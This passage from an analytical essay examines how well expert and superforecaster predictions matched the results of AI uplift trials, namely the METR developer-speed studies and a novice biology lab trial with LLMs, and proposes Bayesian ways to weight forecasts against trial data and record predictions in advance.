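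Economics experts predicted that tasks would take 39% less time with AI, and machine-learning experts predicted 38% less. The developers who did the tasks expected 24% less. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). After finishing, the developers still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time, so first-hand experience barely corrected their estimate.

The experts had received detailed information about the study design, the projects and how many of the developers had used AI tools before, so a vague question is a poor explanation for their error. They had some reason to expect a speed-up, because earlier experiments had found gains of 56% and 21% on artificial tasks. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) covers 14 studies of programming productivity, half of them in controlled laboratory settings, whose designs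 differed widely. The experts may have assumed that results from small, self-contained tasks would carry over to mature projects that the developers already knew very well.

The size of the slowdown is less certain than the headline figure implies. Lijo (2026) reanalysed the public data in *Counting the Bandages* and got 19% or 24%, depending on how he defined the average effect. Because developers did each task only once, either with or without AI, he could only narrow the share of tasks on which AI helped to between 3% and 82%.

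A follow-up study provides a rare test of bias correction. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more).

If these ten developers had again predicted a 24% saving, an analyst correcting for the earlier error would have forecast 19% more time, because tasks in the first trial took 1.57 times as long as the developers had predicted (1.19/0.76). The corrected forecast is outside the new interval, while the uncorrected one is well inside it. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more), and the two forecasts would have missed by similar amounts.

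The follow-up data have serious problems. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR thinks these problems probably make the measured speed-up too small. If so, the corrected forecast would look even worse. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR concludes that newer models speed developers up, although it now considers this trial method unreliable.

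The correction probably failed because the original error had two sources. Some of it may have been lasting optimism about AI, but some came from the weaknesses of early-2025 tools, which developers have since improved. A correction estimated from one trial cannot separate the two.

### Specialists or superforecasters

Superforecasters came closest to the Active Site trial's results in both arms, which is some reason to favour people with a forecasting record, but the differences between groups are noisy. Parry and colleagues report four comparisons, with *P* values from 0.065 (virologists against everyone else, for the LLM arm) to 0.727 (superforecasters against all specialists, for the Internet arm), so none meets the usual standard of 0.05. When they repeatedly resampled the panel, superforecasters gave the lowest medians, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists, in more than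 75% of the samples. The order is probably real, but with groups this small it could be partly luck.

Nearly everyone's forecast was too high, so the group that gave the lowest numbers was bound to do best. The superforecasters' 16% for the LLM arm is closer than the virologists' 40% to any result below 28%. If half of the novices had succeeded, the virologists would have been closer. Superforecasters may understand laboratory trials better, or they may expect less change in general. The benchmark record fits the second explanation, since superforecasters, like the specialists, predicted that the VCT milestone would come much later than it did.

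No weighting of the two groups' estimates can correct an error that both groups share. The estimates were 16% and 40%, and the actual result was 5.2%, so any weighted average would have been too high.

A planner could use different groups for different parts of a question. Superforecasters predicted an 8% success rate for the Internet arm, and the virologists' medians implied that models would multiply the success rate by 1.33. Multiplying the two gives 10.7% for the LLM arm, which is closer to the result than any group's own forecast. But this combination was picked with hindsight, so it shouldn't become a rule until it has worked on a second trial.

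DellaVigna and Vivalt's larger sample supports weighting individuals by their past accuracy rather than their profession. Expertise in a field did not make forecasts more accurate, but the same individuals tended to do well across studies. More confident people were less accurate on average, so a panel should not give them extra weight. Averaging even a small crowd's estimates also helps, according to the Social Science Prediction Platform, the website that collected the forecasts.

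Almost no such individual records exist for AI uplift. Parry and colleagues ranked their respondents on twelve questions, but if novices struggle with everything, anyone who guesses low throughout will look accurate on all twelve. The ranking therefore contains much less information than twelve separate trials would.

Relying only on the best forecasters of the trial would also make little difference to the estimate that matters most for policy, the annual risk of an epidemic. The most accurate fifth gave a median of 0.18%, slightly below the whole panel's 0.3%. Most of the disagreement would remain, since the middle half of this group's answers ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70.

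### Letting data outweigh judgment

Instead of adjusting the experts, an analyst can treat their forecast as a starting point and let results move it. A simple method expresses the forecast as if it came from an earlier study. If the forecast success rate is *m* and the analyst treats it as worth *n*₀ observed people, then after *k* successes among *n* real participants the combined estimate is

(*n*₀*m* + *k*)/(*n*₀ + *n*).

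The forecast success rate for the LLM arm was 27%, and 4 of 77 participants (5.2%) succeeded. If the forecast counts as much as 10 participants (*n*₀ = 10), the combined estimate is (2.7 + 4)/87, or 7.7%. If it counts as much as 50, the estimate is (13.5 + 4)/127, or 13.8%. Raising *n*₀ from 10 to 50 nearly doubles the estimate because it cuts the trial's share of the weight from 89% to 61%.

Past errors should determine that choice. In the usual version of this method, which represents the forecast as a beta distribution, a forecast worth *n*₀ people has a variance of *m*(1 − *m*)/(*n*₀ + 1). If similar forecasts have typically missed by *e*, then

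*n*₀ = *m*(1 − *m*)/*e*² − 1.

Treating a forecast of 27% as worth 50 people assumes that it typically misses by about 6 percentage points, while treating it as worth 10 people assumes a typical miss of about 13 points. The trial's result was much more surprising under the first assumption, which implied a 0.06% chance of four or fewer successes, compared with 4% under the second.

The panel missed by 22 points, which suggests giving a similar forecast about as much weight as data from three trial participants. An analyst can't use that figure to reinterpret the same trial, because she would be counting the result twice, but it is a reasonable starting point for the next one. For the Internet arm, the panel missed by only about 5 points, which implies a weight of around 35 participants. The same people's judgment may therefore deserve about ten times as much weight on what novices can do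 without AI as on what they can do with it. But each figure comes from a single miss, and either could be a fluke.

Estimates for individual tasks were even less accurate. The investigators' six planning assumptions for the core tasks, one for each task in each arm, were typically off by 40 points (root-mean-square error). An estimate with errors that large is less informative than one participant's result. This suggests that a small pilot with real novices is a better way to find out which step will be hard than a long discussion.

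Expert estimates should get more weight when the study is small. The Los Alamos pilot had five people in each arm, so a forecast treated as equivalent to data from ten people per arm would get two-thirds of the weight when combined with the pilot's result.

### How quickly a result goes out of date

The 77 people in the LLM arm should get the full weight of a sample that size only for the models, tasks and kind of novice in the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, partly because newer tools make fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences. The trial is still relevant to a newer model, but it should get less weight.

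A rough calculation shows how much less. On the log-odds scale, the sampling variance of 4 successes in 77 is 1/4 + 1/73, or about 0.26. Suppose the odds of success with a newer model could easily be twice as high or half as high, and treat this factor of two as one standard deviation. That adds a variance of (ln 2)², or 0.48, and the trial is then worth

77 × 0.26/(0.26 + 0.48) ≈ 27 people.

If the odds of success could easily differ from the trial's by a factor of four, the trial should count as only about nine people, and a panel forecast that counts as ten should get about as much weight. Better models should also mostly raise the success rate, so an analyst has to raise the estimate as well as widen its range, and the trial doesn't show how much to raise it.

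*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a forum post, does a similar calculation for the first developer trial. It assumes that results vary between AI trials as much as they do between trials in medicine or economics. With the economics figure, the 95% range for AI's average effect runs from developers taking 55% less time to taking 193% more. Across the post's assumptions, the probability that AI slows developers down on average is only 66–79%, even with no further progress in AI. Nobody knows whether the results of AI trials vary that much, but assuming that they don't vary at all would be much harder to defend.

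Results on one step are also a poor guide to results on another. In the LLM arm, cell culture and cloning results differed by more than 50 points, even with the same people and models.

### Judgment or tests alone

Experts are most clearly worth asking when no trial is possible. Researchers can't run a trial to find out how many people would try to start an epidemic, but Righetti's risk model requires an estimate of that number. He draws on literature that treats expert judgment as the main way to reduce uncertainty about terrorism, because data are scarce. The same literature recommends using simple models, consulting a representative range of experts and including a written discussion alongside the numbers. Numerical estimates also reveal disagreements that words can hide, since two specialists who both call a step "hard" may mean a 1% and a 20% chance of success.

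Another argument for elicitation is that companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, which is too short for a laboratory trial. Righetti's post on METR's website proposes running trials on a separate schedule and tightening safeguards afterwards if a trial finds a problem. He notes that this works only for reversible decisions. A company can add safeguards to a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot take back a model whose weights anyone can download, so someone has to predict the trial's result before the weights are released.

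There is also a reasonable case for ignoring the expert panels and acting on test results alone. A company could announce which safeguards a given score would trigger, and outsiders could check whether it adopted them. Nobody would need to agree on whether the annual risk is 0.3% or 1.5%. The rule also wouldn't depend on conditional forecasts, which were inconsistent in the 2025 FRI survey.

This worked reasonably well while models did worse than specialists on biology benchmarks, because a low score was reassuring. Models now outperform specialists on most of them, so the scores no longer offer much reassurance. Choosing a test also requires the kind of judgment the company had hoped to avoid. A rule based on matching virologists on the VCT would have triggered safeguards in April 2025, but one based on a significant gain in novices' success at the core laboratory tasks would not have triggered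 any that year. To choose between these rules, the company must estimate which result is more informative about real attacks.

Judgments about what models and their users can do should therefore rest on tests wherever recent and relevant ones exist. Expert judgment is still necessary for choosing thresholds, updating old results to new models, and assessing the parts of an attack that nobody can test. Experts' errors so far are a good reason to use wide ranges in those cases, but not to wait for certainty. Righetti notes that safeguards can take months to build, so companies need to start building them before a trial shows that they are necessary.

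### What to record in advance

Both trials produced usable evidence about forecasts because someone collected predictions before the results were known. This is becoming more common elsewhere. When the *Journal of Development Economics* accepts a study before its results are in, it encourages the researchers to post the study on the Social Science Prediction Platform for forecasting. Problems with the existing comparisons suggest what an AI uplift survey should record.

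| What to record | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|
| People, task, time limit, materials, model version and safeguards | Confusing a different test with a bad forecast |
| Exact threshold for success, and what happens if the investigators change it | Arguments like the one that could follow from Active Site's lower threshold for virus production |
| Each respondent's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for both arms | Guessing at expected uplift from two group medians |
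| Each respondent's estimate of current model and human scores | Not knowing whether a date was wrong about progress or about the present |
| What each respondent knows about earlier results | Correcting a forecast that its author has already corrected |
| The scoring rule, and any weights or shrinkage | Choosing the method that looks best afterwards |
| Which results would change a decision, and how | Reinterpreting an unwelcome result |

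Analysts should publish the raw forecast next to the corrected one, so that the next trial can test both the panel's forecast and the correction. In the developers' case, for example, this would have shown within a year that the correction was making the forecasts less accurate.

The companion forecast's predictions for a repeat of the Active Site trial already meet several of these conditions. Parry and colleagues asked respondents to assume the same design, tasks and sample size, and everyone who answered the second time had seen the first results. But Parry and colleagues did not specify which updated models the repeat would use. Two repeats in 2026 with different models could have quite different results, and it is unclear which one should count for the 7% forecast.
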